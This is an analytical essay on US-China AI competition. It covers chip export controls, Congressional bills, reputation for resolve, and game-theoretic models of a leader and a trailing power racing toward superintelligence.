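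China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips even after Washington had approved their sale. Its leaders may think that buying is risky because a president who can allow sales can also stop them. The restrictions weaken the case for allowing sales, because some of Huawei's growth comes from Beijing's own import policy. They also make it less likely that sales would keep China dependent, because a government that wants independence can import a few chips while it builds its own.

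The case for export controls also depends on how long the contest will last. If AI in the next few years will decide it, delaying China is valuable even if the controls speed up the Chinese chip industry later, but the case is much weaker if the contest will last decades. Selling older chips is a compromise, but the H200 can still train models, and each new Nvidia generation adds another chip to the older category.

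### Putting the controls into law

Congress can make a control harder to trade away by putting it in a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. It tried a mild version in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from the annual defense bill.

In 2026 legislators tried again with three bills. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

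| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access to chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Tells officials to negotiate equipment controls with allies, then to impose them on foreign companies directly |

According to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, legislation under discussion could also let Congress review and block sales the administration had approved. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the three bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for at least half a century, but neither chamber had passed the final version. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense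 bill* (2026), as of November the White House had helped with the wording of the bills but not endorsed them.

Domestic politics explains much of the timing. The bills already had supporters in both parties, but the Nvidia scandal and the Democrats' victory in the midterms gave them new momentum. In Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, uses the scandal to accuse Trump of failing to stop foreign espionage. Whatever the legislators' motives, a law would give Trump what Schelling described in the 1950s, a position he can't change unless Congress agrees.

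This could help Trump with Xi, because China would have less reason to use rare earths against a control that the president couldn't lift. But China would have to believe that he couldn't lift it, and its habit of looking to him for relief suggests that it might not. If it retaliated anyway, he would have fewer concessions to offer. Beijing is at least aware of the bills, which it denounced in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

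The satellite law shows that a statute can bind presidents for a long time, as supporters of a commitment want and the former congressman fears. Congress didn't give the president back the power to relax the satellite controls until its defense act for 2013, despite years of industry complaints.

The AI Overwatch Act might bind Trump less than it seems to. He already says China shouldn't have Blackwell chips now, so the ban mostly forbids something he doesn't intend to do. If it became law in December 2026 and lasted only 18 months, it would expire in mid-2028, before the earliest date he has suggested for selling them. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the later version only requires them to get American permission.

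Laws passed by Congress also depend on the president to enforce them. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. Trump took office the day after the deadline and repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law while he negotiated a sale.

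## Reputation for resolve and the links between commitments

If Washington gives up a chip control, Beijing might conclude that American governments give way under pressure, and start to doubt their threats over Taiwan or a future AI red line. A state's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its willingness to accept losses and risks rather than yield. Political scientists disagree about how much rivals consider such reputations, and so about whether a government should ever fight for one.

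### Fighting over something of little value

Schelling thought that American commitments in the Cold War depended on each other. If the United States failed to react in one place, Soviet leaders wouldn't believe it would react in another. In his example, the United States could not let the Soviets have California and still convince them it would fight for Oregon or Florida. If it then attacked in full force when they reached for Texas, they could almost complain of a broken promise, because by letting them into California it had practically told them they could have Texas too.

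He argued that deterrence abroad often means giving distant places some of California's status. The island of Quemoy had so little value to the United States that Washington might have preferred the Communists to take it in 1949. By 1958, U.S. officials believed the United States must not leave Quemoy under duress, because its relations with Communist China were now at stake.

American leaders often reasoned this way. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote President Truman as saying that failing to respond in Korea "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". His secretary of state had earlier left South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. According to their article in War on the Rocks, a 1965 Defense Department memo listed America's reputation as 70% of the reason for staying in Vietnam.

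The payoff table shows when this reasoning is sound. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is determined to race whatever B does, and that otherwise A would yield to a racing B. Since 40% is above the threshold of one in three, B restrains itself, and A can race alone and get 4. Now suppose that before the AI contest begins, the two sides quarrel over something worth only 0.5 to A. A determined A would never give way in this quarrel, so if A does give way, B knows that A isn't determined and races, and A gets 2. An ordinary A should therefore accept a loss of up to 2.5 to keep something worth 0.5.

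If B ignores how the quarrel ended and looks only at what A has at stake in AI, A gets 4 either way, so sacrificing more than 0.5 would be a waste.

### Do rivals judge by past behavior?

Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s, when both countries had a record of backing down. He argues that the Germans went by the military balance instead of this record. They believed the threats when the balance favored Britain and France, and dismissed them when it shifted toward Germany. Press also found no sign that American policymakers in the Cold War predicted Soviet behavior from earlier Soviet retreats.

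In *Calculating Credibility*, Press points out that leaders who ignore their enemies' past actions still assume that their enemies keep track of theirs. *The Politics of “Credibility”*, an article in The American Conservative that quotes this passage, suggests that leaders may think their opponents are more aggressive and irrational than themselves.

Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion in 1996 through psychology. He argued that people attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they welcome to circumstances. A rival therefore attributes a retreat to circumstances and doesn't expect another, but attributes a firm stand to character. On this theory, a state can gain a reputation for resolve among its rivals but can't easily gain one for weakness. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important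 regions.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied the question with data on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently backed down in a dispute without using force. A retreat counted in full the following year, and a tenth less each year after that. They controlled for differences in power, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of disputes the target had recently been in.

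| Comparison | Chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Gave way last year, compared with not in the past ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival it gave way to | About 60% higher |
| Gave way over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

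A retreat mattered as much after the leader responsible had left office as before.

The data contain only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide, so even a doubled risk is usually small. A country's worsening position might also explain both why it gives way and why it attracts new challenges. In Press's account of the 1930s, for example, Germany's growing strength would explain both the Allied retreats and the next German demand. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries with itself at other times, but that removes only the effect of lasting weaknesses. Their result holds without the interwar years, so the 1930s alone can't explain it.

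A critic replying to them in War on the Rocks accepts that a state's record probably influences its rivals, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The critic's argument is about compellence, not deterrence.

### How both sides can be partly right

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think their opponents have looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. A government that sees its rival retreat may conclude that the rival doesn't care much about the issue. In a later crisis, its officials discuss how much the rival cares without mentioning how they formed their opinion. A historian reading the records would find them talking about interests, as Press did, even though their opinion came from the rival's past behavior.

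One example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British colony, in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister believed that Britain wouldn't use force because it had eventually made a deal in every colonial dispute since Suez in 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. The Argentines discussed this record before the invasion, so a study of only the crisis would have missed it. The record misled them, because Britain sent a task force and won the islands back.

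Past behavior probably matters most before a crisis, on the same kind of issue, and when a rival can't easily see how much the other side cares. It should matter less when the stakes and the military balance are plain. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that power and interests play an important role, and that the evidence doesn't support the strong version of Schelling's theory. Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on challenges over territory.

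They also found no reputation effect in disputes over government policy, possibly because these disputes are so varied. An argument over chip licenses is closer to a policy dispute than to a border conflict, and neither side has threatened force over it. The best statistical evidence for reputation therefore gives the least support for such an effect in the kind of AI dispute that has occurred so far.

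### Taiwan, tariffs and allies

The clearest link between AI and another American commitment is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says that America's ability to lead in AI depends on the island's supply chain. A Bloomberg analysis, which the Ukrainian site Glavcom summarized in November 2026, estimates that losing Taiwanese chips could reduce American GDP by more than 3% a year, and that replacing Taiwan as the center of production would take at least a decade.

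This link doesn't depend on reputation. A rival that ignored history, as Press expects rivals to do, could still see that the AI boom has given the United States more reason to defend Taiwan. The same reasoning implies that the American commitment will become less believable as chip production moves to Arizona and Texas.

Trump has made the commitment look negotiable. In May 2026 he said he was holding a Taiwan arms package "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). The $14 billion package would be the largest ever. American law requires Washington to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate a few days later that policy had not changed. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that Beijing is believed to have threatened in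 September to call off Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved the sale.

Lissner and Rapp-Hooper worry in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan* that Beijing will take such statements as proof that the American commitment is weakening. They think that conclusion would be a serious mistake, because American interests in the island are growing and Washington would have to respond to a threat to them. If they are right, China might act because of what American leaders have said, and the United States might then respond to protect its interests. Something similar may have happened in 1950, though Schelling saw no decisive evidence that the secretary of state's speech encouraged the attack on South Korea.

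Trump believes his own reputation protects Taiwan. He told CBS in November 2025 that China would never act while he was president "because they know the consequences", as Fair Observer's *Taiwan's Fate* recounts. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that Chinese leaders might judge the next president partly by what they had learned from Trump.

Tariff threats are probably the least useful for judging resolve on other issues. RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily* says that markets saw Trump's October 2025 threat of a 100% tariff as a bargaining chip he was unlikely to use. Schelling warned that Congress would "cheapen the currency" if it solemnly committed itself to every small place it wanted the Soviets to leave alone. Frequent tariff threats may have lost credibility in the same way, but a rival that discounts them needn't discount a threat of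 war.

Trade also ties Taiwan to the chip controls. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that Taipei plans to criminalize unauthorized shipments of restricted AI hardware to China, partly because of commitments in its 2026 trade deal with Washington. If the United States, Taiwan's protector, later relaxed its own controls, Taiwan would have angered Beijing for a policy that Washington had abandoned.

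On Mercer's theory, allies should judge a retreat more harshly than rivals do, because they don't welcome it and so attribute it to their protector's character. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that keep their alliance commitments are more popular as partners and get better terms. But in an interview with the Cato Institute, the political scientist Joshua Byun disputed that a country needs a reputation for resolve to be credible, citing surveys of opinion in allied countries after the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. Allies may see little connection between leaving Afghanistan and defending them.

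### What Beijing seems to have learned from the chip reversals

The theories predict different reactions to the approval of H20 and H200 sales and the suspension of the affiliates rule.

| Theory | What Beijing should conclude |
|---|---|
| Schelling | Washington will be easier to push on Taiwan and AI red lines too |
| Mercer | Circumstances such as the magnet shortage forced Washington to yield, and it may well stand firm next time |
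| Press | Only China's present leverage and America's present interests matter |
| Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo | Washington cares less about chip controls than it claimed, and perhaps a little less about other issues |

The public Chinese reaction fits Mercer and Press better than Schelling. In *Market will tell how Nvidia's AI chips will fare*, published in the state-run China Daily, Li Yang (2025) attributed the H200 decision to eased trade tensions and said that American technology controls "remain firmly in place". *Acceleration or Autonomy*, by Wang and Delach, describes a Chinese debate about whether Chinese companies should buy the chips. These articles are only modest evidence of what Chinese leaders think, though, because a government that had decided Washington was weak would have little reason to publish that conclusion.

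Western analysts disagree about what the chip sales to China signaled. Those who spoke to Fortune (2025) about the H20 deal saw it as a one-off product of trade negotiations, and the think tank ECIPE called it a negotiated bargain and "not a strategic reversal". The research firm Rhodium Group thought the decision implicitly acknowledged that China's pressure had worked. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, took the H200 approval as further evidence of a more dovish approach to China, the kind of general conclusion Schelling feared a rival would draw. According to Bloomberg's analysis, as relayed by Glavcom, Beijing sees Trump's hesitation over Taiwan as weakness. But that hesitation concerns arms sales, so Beijing could have reached this view without considering chips.

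China's actions are hard to interpret too. Three months after Washington agreed in July to allow H20 sales, China introduced its widest rare-earth controls yet. It may have learned from that decision that such pressure worked, but it was also responding to the affiliates rule, and its control of rare earths gave it leverage regardless of Washington's past actions. In November 2026 it held back from retaliating after the remote access rule took effect, though a government confident that Washington always gives way probably would have retaliated.

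### Linking issues on purpose

A government can try to make retreat on one issue more damaging by insisting that other issues depend on it. Suppose that yielding on AI would also weaken A's threats in three other disputes, lowering its payoff by 0.7 in each. None of these losses alone would commit A to racing, but together they come to 2.1, just over the 2 needed in the payoff table. A president who convinced Beijing that AI, Taiwan and trade were a single test of American will could therefore commit himself more firmly than with a promise about AI alone.

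Yielding on any issue in the group would do this extra damage. A president who had made this case would also find it harder to approve a minor chip license, because Beijing might see the approval as a retreat on everything. If he or his successor yielded anyway, the country would lose on four issues instead of one.

A government also cannot create such a link alone. Schelling wrote that Soviet expectations created it, and neither side fully controlled those expectations. The United States could also strengthen Soviet commitments by accident. If Americans treated every Communist country as a Soviet California, he thought, they would oblige Moscow to defend it as one. American officials who describe every Chinese AI company as part of a national struggle may likewise strengthen Beijing's commitments by making it harder for Chinese leaders to let one of those companies fail.

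Trump usually links issues to bargain rather than to show commitment. A leader who wants to look committed says that he can't give up Taiwan without losing credibility on AI, whereas one who calls Taiwan arms sales a negotiating chip signals that he might trade some of them away. Linking issues in this second way makes yielding easier, because he can present it as a trade. Either leader could say that "everything is connected", so Beijing has to work out which kind of link he means.

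### Red lines without a record

No government is known to have enforced a red line against a rival's superintelligence project, or to have let a rival cross one, so rivals have no relevant behavior to learn from. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a country with no recent retreat was less than half as likely to face a challenge as one that had just given way. A government with no record is therefore better off than one that has recently backed down, but it lacks the protection of having enforced a red line before.

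Resolve on other issues may do little to make a threat against AI projects credible. Washington's willingness to fight over territory might be weak evidence to Beijing that it would sabotage a data center, and MAIM requires each government to treat a rival's research as something close to an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from "ostensibly harmless activity", and that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But it suggests that policymakers might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

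In Press's view, the missing record would not matter, because a rival would look at the interests and power involved. Power is fairly easy to judge, because both countries have nuclear weapons and capable hackers. Interests are harder to judge, because a government's reason to stop a rival's project depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, and the rival may not know what that government believes.

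The first crossing of an AI red line could be especially dangerous, because both governments would know that it was setting a precedent. In the earlier example, B should sabotage A's project only if the chance of war is below one in three. If successful sabotage would also make A believe B's later red lines, and this were worth an extra 0.5 to B, the threshold would rise to about 43%. A has a similar reason to resist, since giving way would teach B that sabotage works.

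## Whether commitment tactics favor the leading or the trailing power

The two sides have mostly been equals in the payoff tables so far. In the real contest the United States is ahead, and a government that expects to win a two-sided race has less reason to yield than one that expects to lose.

### An example with one side ahead

The numbers in this example are invented. Winning is worth 10 to either side, losing 0 and a catastrophe −20. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if both sides race and 10% if only one does. If neither races, each gets 5.

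A side that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The side that yields gets −2, because it loses the race and still faces the 10% risk. If both race, each side gets 0.7 × 10*q* − 0.3 × 20 = 7*q* − 6, where *q* is its chance of winning if they avoid catastrophe.

Against a rival that is bound to race, racing has the same expected payoff as yielding, −2, when a side's chance of winning, *q*, is 4/7, or about 57%. A side with a lower chance prefers to yield, and a side with a higher chance races anyway. The game is chicken only when both sides are below this level, and since their chances add up to one, the leader's must be between 50% and 57%.

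| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff if both race | Trailing side's payoff if both race | Who would yield to a bound rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | −2.5 | Either side |
| 55% | −2.15 | −2.85 | Either side |
| 60% | −1.8 | −3.2 | Only the trailing side |
| 80% | −0.4 | −4.6 | Only the trailing side |

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the trailing side irrevocably commits to racing. The leader still races, because racing gives it −0.4 and yielding gives it −2. The trailing side ends up with −4.6, when it could have had −2 by yielding. Its commitment has led to a race instead of a concession. The leader doesn't need to commit, since it would race whatever its rival did, and the trailing side only has to realize this.

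The leader also has an advantage inside the narrow band where the game is chicken. At 55%, the leader yields only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will race, while the trailing side yields once it is 70% sure. (The general formula for the threshold is 2/(6 − 7*q*).) A commitment that the other side is 80% sure of might therefore work for the leader but fail for its rival.

A greater fear of catastrophe would help the trailing side. If the payoff from a catastrophe were below −28, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning would rather yield than have both sides race. But below −40, neither side would want to race alone, and the game would no longer be chicken.

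The example also assumes that the second racer triples the chance of catastrophe. If it raised that chance only from 10% to 13%, a side would race whenever it had more than about a 7% chance of winning, and neither side could frighten the other into yielding.

### When the leader pauses and its rival races

In the example, a state that yields gives up the prize. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a state that pauses for safety only lowers its chance of winning. Their model has a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and its stable outcomes fall into four "worlds".

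| World | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races |

Which world the states are in depends mainly on the size of the gap and on how bad loss of control would be. Suppose loss of control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, as in the invented example. Suppose also that the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Under the formulas, the states are then in the Trust world if the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice is below about 58%, in Preemption if it is between 58% and 85%, and in Subversion if it is above 85%.

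At 80%, the leader in both models races when its rival races. The trailing side yields in the invented example but races in this one, because a second racer adds much less danger here.

Subversion seems to favor the weaker power. Suppose the Frontrunner would win nine times in ten if both raced. If it pauses while the Laggard races, its chance drops to about 67% and the Laggard's rises from 10% to 33%, but the Frontrunner's own project no longer poses a danger. On a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, pausing is worth about 0.57 to the Frontrunner and racing about 0.47. A large lead therefore makes the Frontrunner more willing to pause, whereas in the invented example it made the leader more stubborn, because the two cases differ in how much the leader loses by pausing.

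However, the Laggard doesn't get this concession by making a commitment. It races because racing is better for it whatever the Frontrunner does, and the Frontrunner pauses because its lead allows it to. Under the formulas, with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty, neither side gains by binding itself to race, no matter how large the gap, because the rival either races in reply or would have paused anyway.

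Roussel and colleagues think Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, because the temptation to cut corners is strongest then. They count some contests that look one-sided as nearly level. When uncertainty is low, a small lead in capability gives the Frontrunner an 80% chance of winning. If it then pauses while the Laggard races, the Laggard becomes the slight favorite, at about 53%.

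The model's main weakness for judging tactics is that each state chooses once. In reality, the leading state could pause, watch what its rival did, and resume.

### What each side knows about the other's progress

Both examples assume that each side knows how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, asked what happens when it doesn't. In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner then uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, a disaster may harm both states.

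"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations: neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own; each state knows only its own; or both states know both. In its model, the first is never more dangerous than the second, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would help it.

When each side can see the other's capability, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close neglect safety to win. The second effect is stronger only in what the paper calls highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. In other races, openness improves safety.

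In the most decisive race possible, when both capabilities are known, the leader's level of safety is the capability gap between the two states divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. With enmity at 0.9, the leader is perfectly safe if the gap is 0.9 or more. The chance of disaster is 50% with a gap of 0.45 and 90% with a gap of 0.09. Revealing both capabilities can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on the size of the gap.

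A trailing power that wants its commitments to be taken seriously will try to look close behind. If it succeeds, the leader may respond by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with Khrushchev's 1957 claim that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. Instead, they believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 more than 1,000.

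The paper attributes the failure to secrecy and suggests that a boast backed by a public demonstration might have worked. But the Sputnik launch, which the paper also describes, was a public demonstration in the same month, and the United States responded to it by speeding up too. The paper explains the difference by saying that the gap in the space race was small. That may be right, but the paper has only one historical case for each combination of gap and information, so the cases illustrate the model without testing it. A simpler reading of both cases is that a rich country tries harder when it thinks it has fallen behind.

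Unlike Khrushchev, South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. A trailing power could also keep its AI project secret, but then it couldn't use the project to frighten the leader.

The paper also considers races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, as it would if the trailing side kept testing its own risky systems. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

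### What weakness offers the trailing side

Schelling's union leaders could hold out because they had no room to give way, and a trailing power can argue similarly that it has little to lose. In the invented example, with the leader's chance at 80%, the trailing side loses 2.6 by racing instead of yielding, while the leader loses 7.4, because it gets −0.4 instead of 7. The trailing side can thus do a lot of damage at fairly little loss to itself. Like the shared risk of losing control, this threat is better leverage for a joint halt, which is worth 5 to each side, than for making the leader hold back alone.

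Fear of domination would make the trailing side's threat to race more believable. If losing is worth −8 to that side instead of 0, yielding is worth −9.2 and racing about −9.1, so it races without needing to bind itself. But a leader that still has an 80% chance of winning, and still values losing at 0, races as well. The trailing side therefore gains nothing from its threat, even though the threat is completely credible.

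The trailing power's nuclear weapons may protect it better than any show of determination about AI. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear state can respond to coercion over a sufficiently important issue by raising the risk of nuclear war. This works at any value of *q*. The threat limits what the leader can do after winning the AI race, but it does not stop the leader from racing.

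A trailing power could also attack the leader's project before it succeeds. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when a state would do this, considering the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it already thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. They conclude that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

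The leader is the likelier attacker, because a state can have a monopoly to protect only if it has already won the race. This goes against the idea that preventive attack is mainly a weapon for the trailing side. The leader may also be more willing to attack because it already has AGI and knows what the technology can do, while a trailing state would have to risk war over a forecast.

Under the invented numbers, both sides may have a similar motive even earlier. Suppose that an attack always stops the other side's project, unless it starts a war as bad as a catastrophe. A trailing side that has yielded gets −2 and could return to the 5 of mutual restraint by attacking, so it should attack if the chance of war is below 28%. If the trailing side has refused to yield, the leader gets −0.4 and could get 7 by destroying its rival's project, so it should attack if the chance of war is below about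 27%. The leader has this motive only because its rival is racing, so a trailing power that commits to racing may provoke an attack on its own data centers.

Both motives depend on what leaders believe about AI. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the finding that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The pressure to attack rises further if they think the change will be fast and the first state's advantage will last. Clark sees a dilemma, because telling officials how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to use force. A trailing government that doubts this forecast has little reason to attack, and its threats to do so will be hard to believe.

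Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that China may have no interest in stopping American AI. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can and try to put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. A government that thinks this way would see losing the race as not much worse than winning it, and could easily yield.

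### Time and chips on the leader's side

A leader that is some months ahead can wait when its rival makes a commitment, and see whether the rival's companies keep going and the money lasts. The trailing side has to convince the leader that the commitment is real before the race is over. The leader could also use part of its lead for safety work without falling behind, an option the trailing side lacks.

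The leader's other advantage is control of the best chips, which lowers its rival's chance of winning even if no one believes a threat. In the invented example, raising the leader's chance from 55% to 60% removes the trailing side's only opportunity to win by commitment. According to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

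The latest controls appear to have had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report from November 2026 that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But the effect may not last, because DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. The podcast gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and quotes the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who said six to nine months. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap might grow to nine months.

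Other estimates compare scores, and several make China look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), found that the performance gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. By late November, however, the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model 47. The index had recently changed its methods, which accounts for a small part of the difference.

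A percentage is a poor guide to a lead in time, because easy tests can't separate strong models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictitious coffee shop. Most got a perfect score for function. The clearest difference was price, with Anthropic's Fable 5 costing $48.99 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 costing $11.91. Cheap models matter a great deal in business, but their prices are weak evidence of who would build superintelligence first.

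None of these estimates gives *q* directly. To get from a lead in months to a chance of winning, one has to guess how much luck could still change the result. Suppose that luck follows a bell curve and typically moves the finish by 6, 12 or 24 months (one standard deviation). The leader's chance of winning would then be:

| Current lead | Luck worth 6 months | Luck worth 12 months | Luck worth 24 months |
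|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 6 months | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 9 months | 93% | 77% | 65% |

The leader in the invented example would yield if its chance of winning were below 57%, and only the top right cell is below that. With a six-month lead, its chance would be that low only if luck were worth more than about 33 months. That is possible if superintelligence is decades away or needs an unexpected breakthrough, and some influential people in China doubt that today's methods will produce it. If superintelligence is a few years away and depends mostly on computing power, a Chinese commitment to race would probably bring no concession from the United States.

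The size of the lead also depends on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. Chinese companies follow American ones by training on the outputs of their models, a method called distillation, and by copying techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work.

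If this is right, a steady six-month gap makes China look closer to winning than it is, since a company can't overtake another just by copying it. Forcing the United States to stop would also be worth less to China than the 7 in the example, because its companies would have to go on without that shelter. But China also has ideas of its own. DeepSeek did a lot with few chips, and 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China.

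Each government's beliefs about *q* matter more than the true value of *q*. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently shown it behind. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. In the invented example, leaders who underestimated their lead would be easier to frighten into yielding. American fear of China seems to have the opposite effect, since people mostly use it to argue for going faster.

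Optimism on both sides would be worse. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks its own chance is 60%, each will race even if it is sure the other will too.

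## When both sides commit

Two governments can end up in a crash even if neither is overconfident, because each may have good reasons to commit itself and find out too late that the other has done the same.

Both sides can end up committed if they act at once, like Schelling's letter writers, who sign before either letter arrives. It can also happen if one side commits without noticing that the other already has. Or a government may make a vow it expects to be able to break, then discover that the consequences of breaking it would be too severe.

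### Why both sides try

Suppose A and B, again equally matched, can each try to commit to racing, and each attempt succeeds one time in four. A president might vow never to slow down, for instance, without knowing whether voters care enough to hold him to it. A failed attempt costs nothing. Both sides learn which attempts succeeded before they choose, and an uncommitted side yields to a committed one. If neither is committed, both show restraint. (Mutual restraint isn't stable in chicken, so they would need some agreement to support it.) The original payoffs then give these averages:

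| | B doesn't try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 3, 3 | 2.75, 3.25 |
| **A tries** | 3.25, 2.75 | 2.81, 2.81 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whether or not the other tries. If both try, there is a 9 in 16 chance that neither succeeds, a 6 in 16 chance that exactly one does, and a 1 in 16 chance that both do and they crash. Each side's average payoff is then 2.81, compared with 3 if neither had tried. The choice of whether to try is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although the underlying contest is still a game of chicken.

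When attempts to commit are reliable enough, the contest over who commits becomes a game of chicken itself. If each attempt succeeds with chance *q*, a side whose rival tries gets 3 − 3*q*² by trying too and 3 − *q* by not trying, so trying is better only if *q* is below one in three. When attempts succeed half the time, a side gets 3.5 if it alone tries, 3 if neither side does, 2.5 if only its rival does, and 2.25 if both do, which is the order of payoffs in chicken.

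That game has two stable outcomes in which only one side tries, and neither leads to a crash. But if the two sides can't settle who gets to try and each chooses at random, each tries two times in three. They then crash one time in nine and get an average payoff of 2.67, as in the original game without commitments. The crash rate and average payoff are the same for any *q* above one in three, because each side still ends up committed one time in three.

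A worse crash lowers the cutoff. If the crash payoff is −20, attempts must succeed less than about 4.3% of the time for trying to commit to be better whatever the rival does. Governments that fear a catastrophe should therefore be most willing to try commitments that probably won't hold.

Secrecy makes a crash more likely. Suppose each side learns only whether its own attempt has succeeded. With the original payoffs, an uncommitted A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is committed, which isn't enough to make A yield. If A expects an uncommitted B to show restraint, A does better to race, so the agreement that supported mutual restraint breaks down. In the symmetric equilibrium, an uncommitted side races one time in nine. This brings each side's total chance of racing to one in three, so they crash one time in nine instead of one in 16.

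Now suppose each government makes a vow as a bluff, believing that the penalty for breaking it would be 1 and that it could therefore yield if the other raced. If the true penalty is 2.5, yielding is worth −0.5 and crashing is worth 0, so both race on.

### Crawford's model and what followed

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model of incompatible commitments in 1982. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) analyzes a slightly simpler version. Two players want to divide a pie, and each announces how much he wants without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the whole pie, the players get what they asked for and share anything left over. If they total more, each player privately learns how much he would lose by backing down. With probability *q* the loss is greater than the value of the whole pie, so he has to insist.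 Otherwise it is zero. Each then insists or accepts the other's offer, and if both insist, neither gets any pie.

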